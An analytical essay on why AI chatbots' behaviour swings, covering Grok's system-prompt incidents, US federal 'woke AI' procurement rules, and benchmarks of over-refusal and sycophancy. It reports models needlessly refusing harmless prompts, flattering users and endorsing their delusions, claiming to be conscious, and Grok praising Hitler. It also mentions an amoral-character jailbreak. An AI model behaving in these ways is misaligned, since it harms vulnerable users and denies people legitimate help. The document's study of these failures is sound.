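xAI had already had trouble with its prompts. On 14 May Grok spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other things, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in a statement carried by IT-Online. Whoever did it had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks,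 a team to watch Grok around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI did not name the person responsible or disclose how they had changed the model, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok offered its own version of the instruction, but a chatbot's account of its prompt may be invented.

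The worst failure began late on 7 July, when xAI released an update that accidentally brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI paused Grok's replies on X, and Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

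To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system and see whether the fault disappears. It blamed three instructions in Grok's prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes from xAI's explanation: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread. Ablation is much easier with a prompt than with a model's training, because an engineer can delete a line and try again in minutes.

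The explanation is plausible but convenient for xAI, because it attributes the posts to forgotten code and omits the instruction the company had deliberately added a few days earlier. The Decoder connects the posts with that newer instruction. Both could have contributed, since they pushed in the same direction. To find out, an outsider would have to run the old code and the prompts on the same threads.

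xAI apologised and removed the old code. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers. The instruction added over the 4 July weekend had already required such claims to be well substantiated. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*, the revised prompts specified that the support must be "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

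The July posts, in which Grok praised Hitler, look like an overcorrection. xAI had set out to make Grok less "woke" and then admitted that something had gone wrong. The answer about fertility rates, by contrast, matched Musk's own views, so from his position the change had worked.

### Why a few lines can change so much

A language model has learned from text by people of almost every political persuasion and can imitate most of them, and the system prompt steers which ones it imitates. An instruction to distrust the media can change its answers about both taxes and crime, because the model gives less weight to sources it would otherwise have relied on. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the prompts caused much of the slant in Grok's answers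 on X.

The May incident suggests that one determined employee may be enough to change a system prompt, because the edit needs no retraining. OpenAI, by contrast, tested the update that made its assistant flatter users before releasing it.

An instruction can look harmless to its writer because its effect depends on the text that follows it. For example, telling Grok to match the tone of a post does no harm when the post is about gardening. The 41 survey questions would probably not have exposed the fault behind the MechaHitler posts, because they did not include a hateful thread for Grok to copy.

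Prompts are a crude way to change a model's politics. Musk presumably did not want Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination to move left. In a 13 July post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he blamed the training data, complaining that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense. Changing that data would mean retraining the model.

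### What outsiders can check

Publishing the prompts let outsiders check Grok's behaviour against its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that when users said in early July that Grok had moved to the right, an expert pointed to a change in its instructions as the likely reason. Reporters could also rerun old prompts and compare the answers. In mid-July xAI admitted that Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes looked up what Musk or the company had said when someone asked for its opinion. Willison (2025) found the fix in the published prompts on GitHub, where xAI had added a line instructing Grok to rely on its "independent analysis".

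According to xAI, the fault arose because Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so searched for those of its maker. When one user asked Grok to choose a side between Israel and the Palestinians in one word, it read Musk's posts before answering, according to SpaceDaily. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions. If xAI's account is right, Musk's opinions could influence Grok without anyone having written an instruction to follow them, and reading the prompt wouldn't reveal that influence.

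Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Willison searched the published history for the line about offending politically correct people but could not find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended automating this. Even a complete prompt would not show what Grok had learned in training or which posts on X it would draw on. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes one researcher's estimate that Grok made misleading claims about climate change around 10% of the time. It names posts on X as one possible source.

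xAI still published more than most of its competitors. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic also released prompts for its chat apps, while OpenAI, Google and Meta released none for their most advanced systems. Grok's political swings are therefore unusually well documented partly because xAI made its prompts public. A similar edit at a more secretive company would be much harder to trace.

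### The sexualised images of early 2026

In early 2026, users got Grok's image tools to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases of children, into sexualised pictures, which then spread on X. Regulators in Europe opened an investigation, and some Asian countries took Grok off the market (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

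The first restriction did not address the fault, because subscribers could still use the tool to humiliate people. It also took the tool away from people who had used it harmlessly. The second restriction addressed the fault more directly. To judge whether it went too far, one would need to know how often Grok now refuses innocent edits, such as a swimwear shop's changes to its own catalogue.

Regulators, unlike Musk's critics on X, could block Grok in a whole country, whether or not Musk agreed with the complaint.

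### What the order on "woke AI" requires

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after xAI noticed the MechaHitler posts. The order does not mention the posts. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which closely matches the complaints about Gemini's pictures seventeen months earlier.

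The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

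The order binds the agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold on the private market. A company that breaks the terms and does not fix the breach can lose its contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgements that users can find out about, so companies can meet it by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. A company could arguably sell a model with openly slanted instructions, as long as its factual answers were truthful. xAI's published prompts would fit this rule fairly well.

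The detailed guidance came on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline, in a memo by Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, the system or its data
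- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests when they think a particular use requires them. The memo suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, but it sets no pass mark. A tester might ask for the best argument for a higher minimum wage, then the best argument against it, and check whether one answer is shorter or more grudging.

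The memo also exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

Putting neutrality into a contract proved difficult. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, proposed terms barring vendors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a revised draft that summer, partly over the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

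GSA then dropped that ban. Its final clause, which took effect on 19 October, calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model significantly more biased or less safe. Grok's instructions changed at least three times between 7 and 15 July 2025. At that pace, a report filed on time could describe a version that had already been replaced.

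The Pentagon stayed closer to the original order. On 20 October it issued contract templates containing the two principles, and its memo called compliance with the White House directives mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Pentagon buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

### Whether the order changed any model

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order but before the guidance. They may have had federal customers in mind. But at least some of the change began before Trump signed the order. OpenAI had revised its Model Spec in favour of "intellectual freedom" five months earlier, in February.

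The public evidence can't show whether the order changed how any assistant answers. Vendors give their documents to the agencies, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them. A company can also sell the government a separate version with its own instructions. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules on AI, points out that the public can't see what these versions are or how they perform in tests. The best measurement of a politically motivated change, the Times test of Grok, covers prompts that predate the order.

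Researchers could ask the public and government versions of each model the same questions before and after the new terms entered its contract. Comparing the two versions would help separate the order's effect from the company's other changes over the same period.

Grok's continued availability to government users suggests that the order was weakly enforced at first. A coalition of campaign groups, including Hickok's, warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order. In March 2026 Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform used by more than three million people. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the guidance existed, for 42 cents per agency.

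At that price, a company is hardly selling to the government for the immediate revenue. It may care more about future contracts or the risk of being shut out. Anthropic was shut out in early 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. That dispute was about Anthropic's limits on how the military could use the model, not "woke" answers, but other companies will have noticed it.

### Demands and error reports

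When someone reports an error, they and the company agree on how the assistant should have behaved. xAI, for example, did not defend Grok's praise for Hitler or its outbursts about South Africa. But people who make political demands may disagree with the company about how the assistant should behave. There is no agreement on what most threatens Western civilisation, so Grok replaced one opinion with another when it changed its answer from misinformation to low fertility.

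Suppose political slant is scored from -10 (left) to +10 (right), and a model scores -3, its owner wants +3 and most of its users want 0. An update that moves the model to +3 gives the owner what he wanted but overshoots what most users want by three points. Better measurement won't settle the disagreement, because the owner and the users can agree on the model's score and still want different ones.

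Many complaints about "woke AI" combine a factual error with a political objection. A picture of a Black Viking was historically wrong whatever one thinks of diversity programmes, and Google admitted that it was. The executive order treats that error as evidence against a set of ideas that includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Someone who considers systemic racism a well-supported finding would see a model that avoids the subject as less truthful. Vought's memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out the order's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, which makes the rule sound more even-handed than the order it implements.

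A lawsuit over a chatbot's factual error can also lead to broader work on political bias. In 2025 Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation. He said its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI.

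Meta could have corrected its false statement about Starbuck without taking a view on how a chatbot should discuss politics, but the settlement gave him a say in that too. The families suing OpenAI want it to make ChatGPT more careful, whereas this case put pressure on Meta over its models' politics, though no court had ruled on whether the models were biased. The settlement alone does not show that Starbuck's advice changed any of Meta's models.

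### Who should decide

The argument for political accountability is that somebody already chooses how these systems talk about politics. At xAI that person was often Musk, whose instructions could reach every user overnight, and whom voters had not elected and could not remove as they can a government. A government also has good reason to set standards for what it buys with public money. An agency that uses a model to summarise evidence needs to know whether somebody has instructed it to treat certain sources as unreliable. The image scandal strengthens the argument, because the people in the pictures were often not Grok's customers and could not protect themselves by cancelling a subscription.

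The main argument against it is that officials have political preferences too, and more power to enforce them. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for rejecting vendors whose answers officials dislike. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she says the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another campaign group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. A practical problem is that companies may have to retune their models after every election if each new administration has its own idea of neutrality.

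These objections are strongest against rules about viewpoint and much weaker against a rule requiring a company to disclose its instructions, report large changes promptly and allow independent testing of the result. Such a rule would have helped outsiders investigate Grok's behaviour in July 2025 without requiring an official to settle contested questions such as how many genders there are. The federal rules include some of these requirements, but Hickok points out that Vought's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and that complaints about a model usually go to the company that made it.

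## How large the swings are when outsiders measure them

The New York Times measured how far Grok's politics had moved by asking different versions the same 41 questions. Few people have tested flattery or caution that way, and most of what the public knows about ChatGPT's swings comes from users, journalists and OpenAI itself. The independent tests that compare versions show one large rise and fall, in how readily OpenAI's models go along with a user's delusions. They also show that needless refusals have mostly fallen since 2023. None of them measured the lecturing tone that users complained about in early 2026.

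### Refusals since 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT‑4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT‑3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT‑4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak that asks the chatbot to play an amoral character, answering 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June.

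These results can't show over-refusal, because a model should refuse those questions. A set of 1,506 questions from opinion polls is a better test. GPT‑4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June, when it sometimes replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a chatbot should have opinions on subjects such as America's future importance in the world.

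Some of the study's other results partly measured formatting. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT‑4's answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The model had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. Developers whose software broke had a fair complaint, but GPT‑4 had not become worse at solving such problems.

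In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test of needless refusals than XSTest, the earlier set of 250 harmless questions. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. One is a question about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered. Like XSTest, OR-Bench also includes harmful prompts, 600 in all.

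Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both sets of prompts. The link is not inevitable, though. The GPT‑4 models refused many more harmful prompts than the January 2024 version of GPT‑3.5, but a similarly small number of harmless ones.

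Cui and colleagues tested more directly whether tightening a model makes it refuse too much, which a correlation between different models can't prove. They added a system prompt that told models to be helpful and safe. GPT‑3.5 then refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral's largest model refused about 20% more harmful prompts but only 10% more harmless ones. Such different responses to the same instruction help explain why a company can misjudge how much caution to add.

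Several model families became less restrictive. On the hard prompts, the refusal rate for Meta's 70-billion-parameter models fell from 96% for Llama 2 to 37.7% for Llama 3 and 3% for Llama 3.1. Anthropic's rate fell from 99.8% for Claude 2.1 to 91% for Claude 3 Opus and 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's rate rose from 9.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its models also became much safer.

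The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. The hard prompts were ones that the newest models of the time had refused, which probably makes those models look worse than they should and later models look better than they should. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these prompts but, by Anthropic's count, only 9% of XSTest's safe ones, so scores from the two tests can't be compared.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals through the summer of 2025 by repeatedly asking models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, such as gun policy. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT‑5 refused less than GPT‑4.1 on almost every topic. Repeating an encyclopedia article is a simple request, so this test would miss a model that helps but lectures first.

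### Delusions and praise in OpenAI's models

The clearest evidence of a swing comes from real conversations that went wrong. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had caused them psychological harm. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, in some cases, tried to discourage harm. They gave each tested model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. For the user's following message, they used the original log again, without the model's reply, so that every model received the same history.

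GPT‑5.1 then judged each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. In earlier checks against human labels, this method was right about 78% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not to confirm small ones.

GPT‑4 Turbo showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as claiming to be sentient, in 32.3% of the relevant replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT‑4o and 15.6% for GPT‑5.4. The 18-point rise from GPT‑4 Turbo to GPT‑4o has a margin of error of about four points, and it persisted when the researchers left out any one of the 18 people.

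The table below lists OpenAI's models by the date of the version tested. The refusal figures come from Cui and colleagues, and the other two columns come from Moore and colleagues. A dash means neither study tested that version for that behaviour.

| Version | Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Replies with positive affirmation | Replies endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 57.4% | – | – |
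| June 2023 | GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 38.4% | – | – |
| January 2024 | GPT‑3.5 Turbo | 12.7% | – | – |
| April 2024 | GPT‑4 Turbo | 12.7% | 64.3% | 18.5% |
| May 2024 | GPT‑4o | 6.7% | – | – |
| August 2024 | GPT‑4o | 13.0% | – | – |
| November 2024 | GPT‑4o | – | 88.6% | 36.7% |
| April 2025 | GPT‑4.1 | – | 86.8% | 32.1% |
| April 2025 | GPT‑4o, the withdrawn update | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | GPT‑5 | – | – | – |
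| December 2025 | GPT‑5.2 Instant | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | GPT‑5.3 Instant | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | GPT‑5.4 | – | 61.7% | 1.2% |

Only GPT‑4 Turbo has figures for both refusals and agreement, and the models that caused the most controversy have neither. The GPT‑3.5 figures have some outside support, since Chen and colleagues also found that model a little less restrictive in June 2023 than in March. But part of the later fall in refusals made the model less safe, and the January 2024 version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

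The percentages for affirmation and delusion come from conversations the researchers chose because they contained those behaviours, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. About 64% of the original replies also came from GPT‑4o. A model continuing its own earlier replies may repeat their behaviour more readily than another model would, which could exaggerate GPT‑4o's score. But GPT‑4.1 scored almost as high, so this is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

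GPT‑5.4 affirmed users about as often as GPT‑4 Turbo did, but it almost never endorsed a delusion. It attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 6.7% of replies, compared with 23.6% for GPT‑4 Turbo and 45.1% for GPT‑4o. But it summed up users' thoughts and feelings for them more often than any of the older models. The overall sycophancy score doesn't show these differences, since GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑4 Turbo both scored about 21%. A psychiatrist might see a large improvement in GPT‑5.4 even if an irritated user notices little change.

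### The same delusion put to five models

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London studied how a long conversation changes the way models from four companies respond to a delusion. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. By the end of a 116-turn conversation with Lee, GPT‑5 Instant was calling itself Anima and claiming to be conscious.

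The researchers sent worrying messages to five models after none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. In one message, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on each of several behaviours. The risk score averages four of these, including accepting the delusion and adding to it. The safety score averages four others, including challenging the delusion and suggesting outside help.

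The next table sets these scores beside the results of the replayed conversations, which used later models from most of the same companies.

| Company | Model in Lee's conversation | Risk | Safety | Model in the replayed conversations | Replies endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Grok 4.20 | 62.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% |
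| OpenAI | GPT‑4o (May 2024) | 1.51 | 0.37 | GPT‑4o (November 2024) | 36.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT‑5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | GPT‑5.4 | 1.2% |

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing different companies' models in their data because the release dates differ, but two teams using different methods ranked the models in much the same order. When a user described a malevolent figure in the mirror, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended driving an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards. Claude and GPT‑5.2 often stopped going along with the story, admitted that they had encouraged it, and urged the user to get help.

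GPT‑4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 after all 116 turns. Claude and GPT‑5.2 became safer as the conversation grew longer. That result is encouraging but may not hold for real users. When Moore and colleagues put 350 extra messages before the replayed conversations, GPT‑5.4's failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41.1%. Lee's messages became steadily more alarming, which may have made his illness easier to recognise than it would be in a real chat. Nicholls and colleagues also tested only one invented user and generally collected a single reply to each message.

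A third study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), tested the ChatGPT website itself. Another model played the user, while students copied its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. After weighting for severity, GPT‑4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT‑5. But GPT‑5, which many people who missed GPT‑4o had called cold, still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and rarely pushed back.

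### Whether the alternation is real

OpenAI's models became much more willing to go along with a delusion between April and November 2024, then much less willing by March 2026. The rise began well before the update that people ridiculed in April 2025, so the ridicule shows when users noticed the problem more than when it started. On agreement, these tests support half of the public story that ChatGPT swings between too cautious and too agreeable. The other half would require evidence that the later models went too far and became cold or needlessly contradictory, which none of these tests measured.

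Refusal rates mostly fit a different account, in which models improve steadily and the complaints are mostly noise. Llama, Claude and GPT‑3.5 all came to refuse fewer harmless prompts, and GPT‑5 refused less than GPT‑4.1. But GPT‑4 became stricter in the spring of 2023, and Gemini did in 2024. OR-Bench's published figures also stop in 2024, so they don't cover the period that matters most.

The most convincing explanation is that tone, refusals and agreement move separately, but the public treats them as one thing. GPT‑5.2 Instant, the best example, had the lowest risk score of the five models in Lee's conversation, yet people on Reddit found it infantilising. Models got credit for showing concern about the user's wellbeing and for calming the conversation down. Every message in the test came from someone who needed that, so a model could not lose points for soothing someone who was fine.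 The same habits may explain both GPT‑5.2's safety score and its bad reviews.

New measurements could change this judgement. Suppose the refusal rate on OR-Bench was 5% for GPT‑5.1, 30% for GPT‑5.2 and 5% for GPT‑5.3 (invented figures). That would be a real swing in refusals, and the complaints of early 2026 would look much less like a dispute about tone.

### Versions that change or disappear

Such a test is hard to run because a model can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT‑5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with an earlier run of the same test in mid-August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the ratio was roughly reversed, so the August figures no longer described the model. OpenAI's mental health update of 3 October may be the reason.

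Other changes affect a single topic and come unannounced. In August 2025 GPT‑4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT‑5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills at about the same time, but nothing shows that OpenAI was responding to it. Dai and colleagues noticed both changes because they kept repeating their test, and would have missed them had they tested each model only at launch.

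Most researchers also test models through the API, while most people use the app. GPT‑4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred users to outside help about 40 times more often on the website. Extra filters, a different system prompt or the router that OpenAI used for sensitive conversations could explain this, but Kirgis and colleagues could not tell which. For GPT‑5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The API results in the tables could therefore overstate how badly one version behaves for most users and understate it for another.

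Some versions are no longer available, including the flattering update of April 2025 and the GPT‑4o that ChatGPT ran on later. In the two delusion studies, researchers tested GPT‑4o versions from May or November 2024. The Insider reports that an OpenAI spokesman, responding to the lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, stressed that she had used an early version of ChatGPT. Outsiders can no longer put her questions to that version. OpenAI could allow such checks by keeping withdrawn models available to researchers.

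## What the channels have in common: delay, salience and one-sided signals

By the time Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI over her death, the company had withdrawn the version of ChatGPT she used. The suit may establish faults in that version, but OpenAI can't learn from it whether the current one shares them. Feedback from other channels also arrives late, though usually with a shorter delay. Vivid faults get more attention than common ones, and most channels carry mainly one kind of complaint. A company can therefore correct too far even when every complaint is true.

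### The channels side by side

The table compares eight channels, with timings from the main cases since 2023.

| Channel | From fault to signal | From signal to change | Who is heard | Fault reported | Shows how common the fault is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 1 to 3 days (GPT‑4o's flattery); about 3 weeks (Gemini's pictures) | Hours to a few days | People whose posts spread | Strange, funny or offensive answers | No |
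| Press | 9 days (Bing) | 1 day (Bing's turn limit) | Journalists and their sources | Alarming or embarrassing behaviour | Rarely |
| User ratings | Seconds | Probably weeks, through retraining | Users who click | Answers that displease at once | Only among rated answers |
| A/B tests | Before full release | At the launch decision | A small sample of users | Versions that people like or use less | Only if users notice and dislike it |
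| Usage figures | Weeks or months | Weeks (the friendlier ChatGPT promised in October 2025) | Everyone who stays or leaves | Weak growth or falling use, with no reason given | No |
| Protest | Same day (GPT‑5) | 1 day to a promise, 5 to GPT‑4o's return; no reversal in 2026 | Users attached to a model | Lost warmth or choice | No |
| Lawsuits | 4½ months (Adam Raine); 8½ months (Bowen Wan) | Same day for a statement, 5 weeks for parental controls | Injured people, families, states | Serious harm | No |
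| Politics | Hours or days (Musk); 17 months (the order on "woke AI") | Days (Grok's prompt); unknown for the order | Owners, officials, campaigners | Political slant | Rarely |

These timings come from a handful of cases, and a change that followed a signal did not necessarily result from it. The timings also depend on which signal is treated as the first. For example, Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney 86 days before Microsoft limited Bing's conversations, but Microsoft acted only after the later publicity.

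The fastest outside channels don't show how common a fault is. User ratings and A/B tests do produce percentages, but they measure whether people liked an answer, which doesn't help when people like the fault. Usage figures are even harder to interpret. In early 2026, according to TechRadar, anger over the loss of GPT‑4o added to a campaign to cancel ChatGPT that had begun after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Usage figures don't distinguish customers who left because of the chatbot's tone from those who left because of military contracts.

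Companies rely on complaints partly because their own tests miss so much. GPT‑5.3 Instant, which replaced the preachy model in March 2026, was meant to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow. Benchmarks don't capture these qualities, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* points out. OpenAI announced the model by saying "We heard your feedback loud and clear", in a post quoted by Entrepreneur, but loud feedback can come from a small number of people.

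### How delay turns a correction into an overcorrection

A small model shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any company. Let x be the distance between an assistant's behaviour and the behaviour its maker intended, with positive numbers for too agreeable and negative numbers for too cold. Time, t, counts rounds of updates. In each round the company makes a correction of strength k, but its information is one round old:

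x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Suppose the assistant has been too agreeable by 1 for at least two rounds when the company starts to correct it.

| Round | k = 0.25 | k = 0.8 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.76 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.91 |

With k = 0.8, the first correction reduces the fault to 0.2. But the company's next report still describes the assistant as it was before that correction, so the company subtracts another 0.8 and makes the assistant too cold. The company then receives the report of 0.2 and makes the assistant colder still. With k = 0.25, the fault fades without changing sign.

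To find the thresholds, suppose x is multiplied by the same number, r, in every round. Substituting this into the equation gives r² − r + k = 0, so r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. If k is 1/4 or less, r is a real number between 0 and 1, and the fault shrinks steadily. If k is above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, and x swings from one side of zero to the other. Each round multiplies the size of the swings by √k, so they die out if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

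*On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays* (Braverman and Johnson, 2019) gives an example on each side of the lower threshold. At k = 1/4 the equation has a solution that halves at every step, while at k = 0.27 every solution oscillates. Nobody would notice the difference in practice, because from the same starting point as in the table, k = 0.27 first overshoots in the tenth round, and the overshoot never exceeds a thousandth of the original fault. At k = 0.5 the overshoot reaches a quarter of it, which users might well notice.

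Older information calls for gentler corrections. Berezansky and Braverman (2009) state the general rule in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*. If the information is d rounds old, the company can avoid overshooting only if k, the share of the reported fault it removes each round, is no greater than dᵈ/(d+1)ᵈ⁺¹. This limit is 0.25 for a delay of one round, about 0.15 for two and about 0.03 for twelve. If a round lasts a month, a company acting on year-old information should remove at most about 3% of the reported fault each month to avoid overshooting.

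This creates a dilemma when the slower information is better. After withdrawing the flattering GPT‑4o, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, Engadget reported. Someone who took ChatGPT's advice a year ago can judge it better than someone who received it a minute ago. But OpenAI would have to wait for that judgement, and by then would probably have changed the model several times.

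Mixing information of different ages can also cause overshoot. Braverman and Johnson show that this can happen at k = 1/4 if the delay varies, even if it never exceeds one round. In their example, one part of the series fades more slowly than another, and the equation eventually corrects the faster-fading part using a value from the slower one. A company could make a similar mistake by tuning a nearly repaired model in response to complaints about an older, worse version.

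People often handle such delays badly. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes an experiment in which participants managed stocks in a simulated beer business, where orders took time to arrive. Their stocks swung widely because they failed to allow for orders they had placed but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. Most participants blamed outside events for the swings they had caused.

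OpenAI may have done something similar in the autumn of 2025, when it announced or introduced several safeguards within six weeks. It began each one before it could have known how well the previous one would work. But the safeguards were meant for partly different groups, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that it misjudged their combined effect.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the company knows the exact size of an old fault, but a real company may have only a rough impression. It measures all behaviour on a single scale, although tone, refusals and agreement can change separately. It keeps k fixed, whereas a company may ignore a fault for months and then respond all at once. It also does not account for corrections already under way. Engineers who subtract those corrections from the fault size in the old report can use k = 0.8 without overshooting.

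### How a vivid case strengthens the correction

Microsoft limited Bing's conversations the day after Kevin Roose's column appeared, so delay explains little of that overcorrection. If a company has up-to-date information, the equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), and the behaviour overshoots only if k is greater than 1, meaning the company corrects by more than the full size of the fault. A vivid case can lead a company to do this because of its salience, the quality of a signal that holds executives' attention however rare the fault is.

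ChatGPT's size makes even very rare faults visible. It has about 900 million weekly users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Suppose, with invented rates, that each user has ten conversations a week and that one conversation in a million produces a grotesque answer. The average user would see one about every 1,900 years. But ChatGPT would give 9,000 a week, and if one recipient in a hundred posted a screenshot, 90 would appear online each week.

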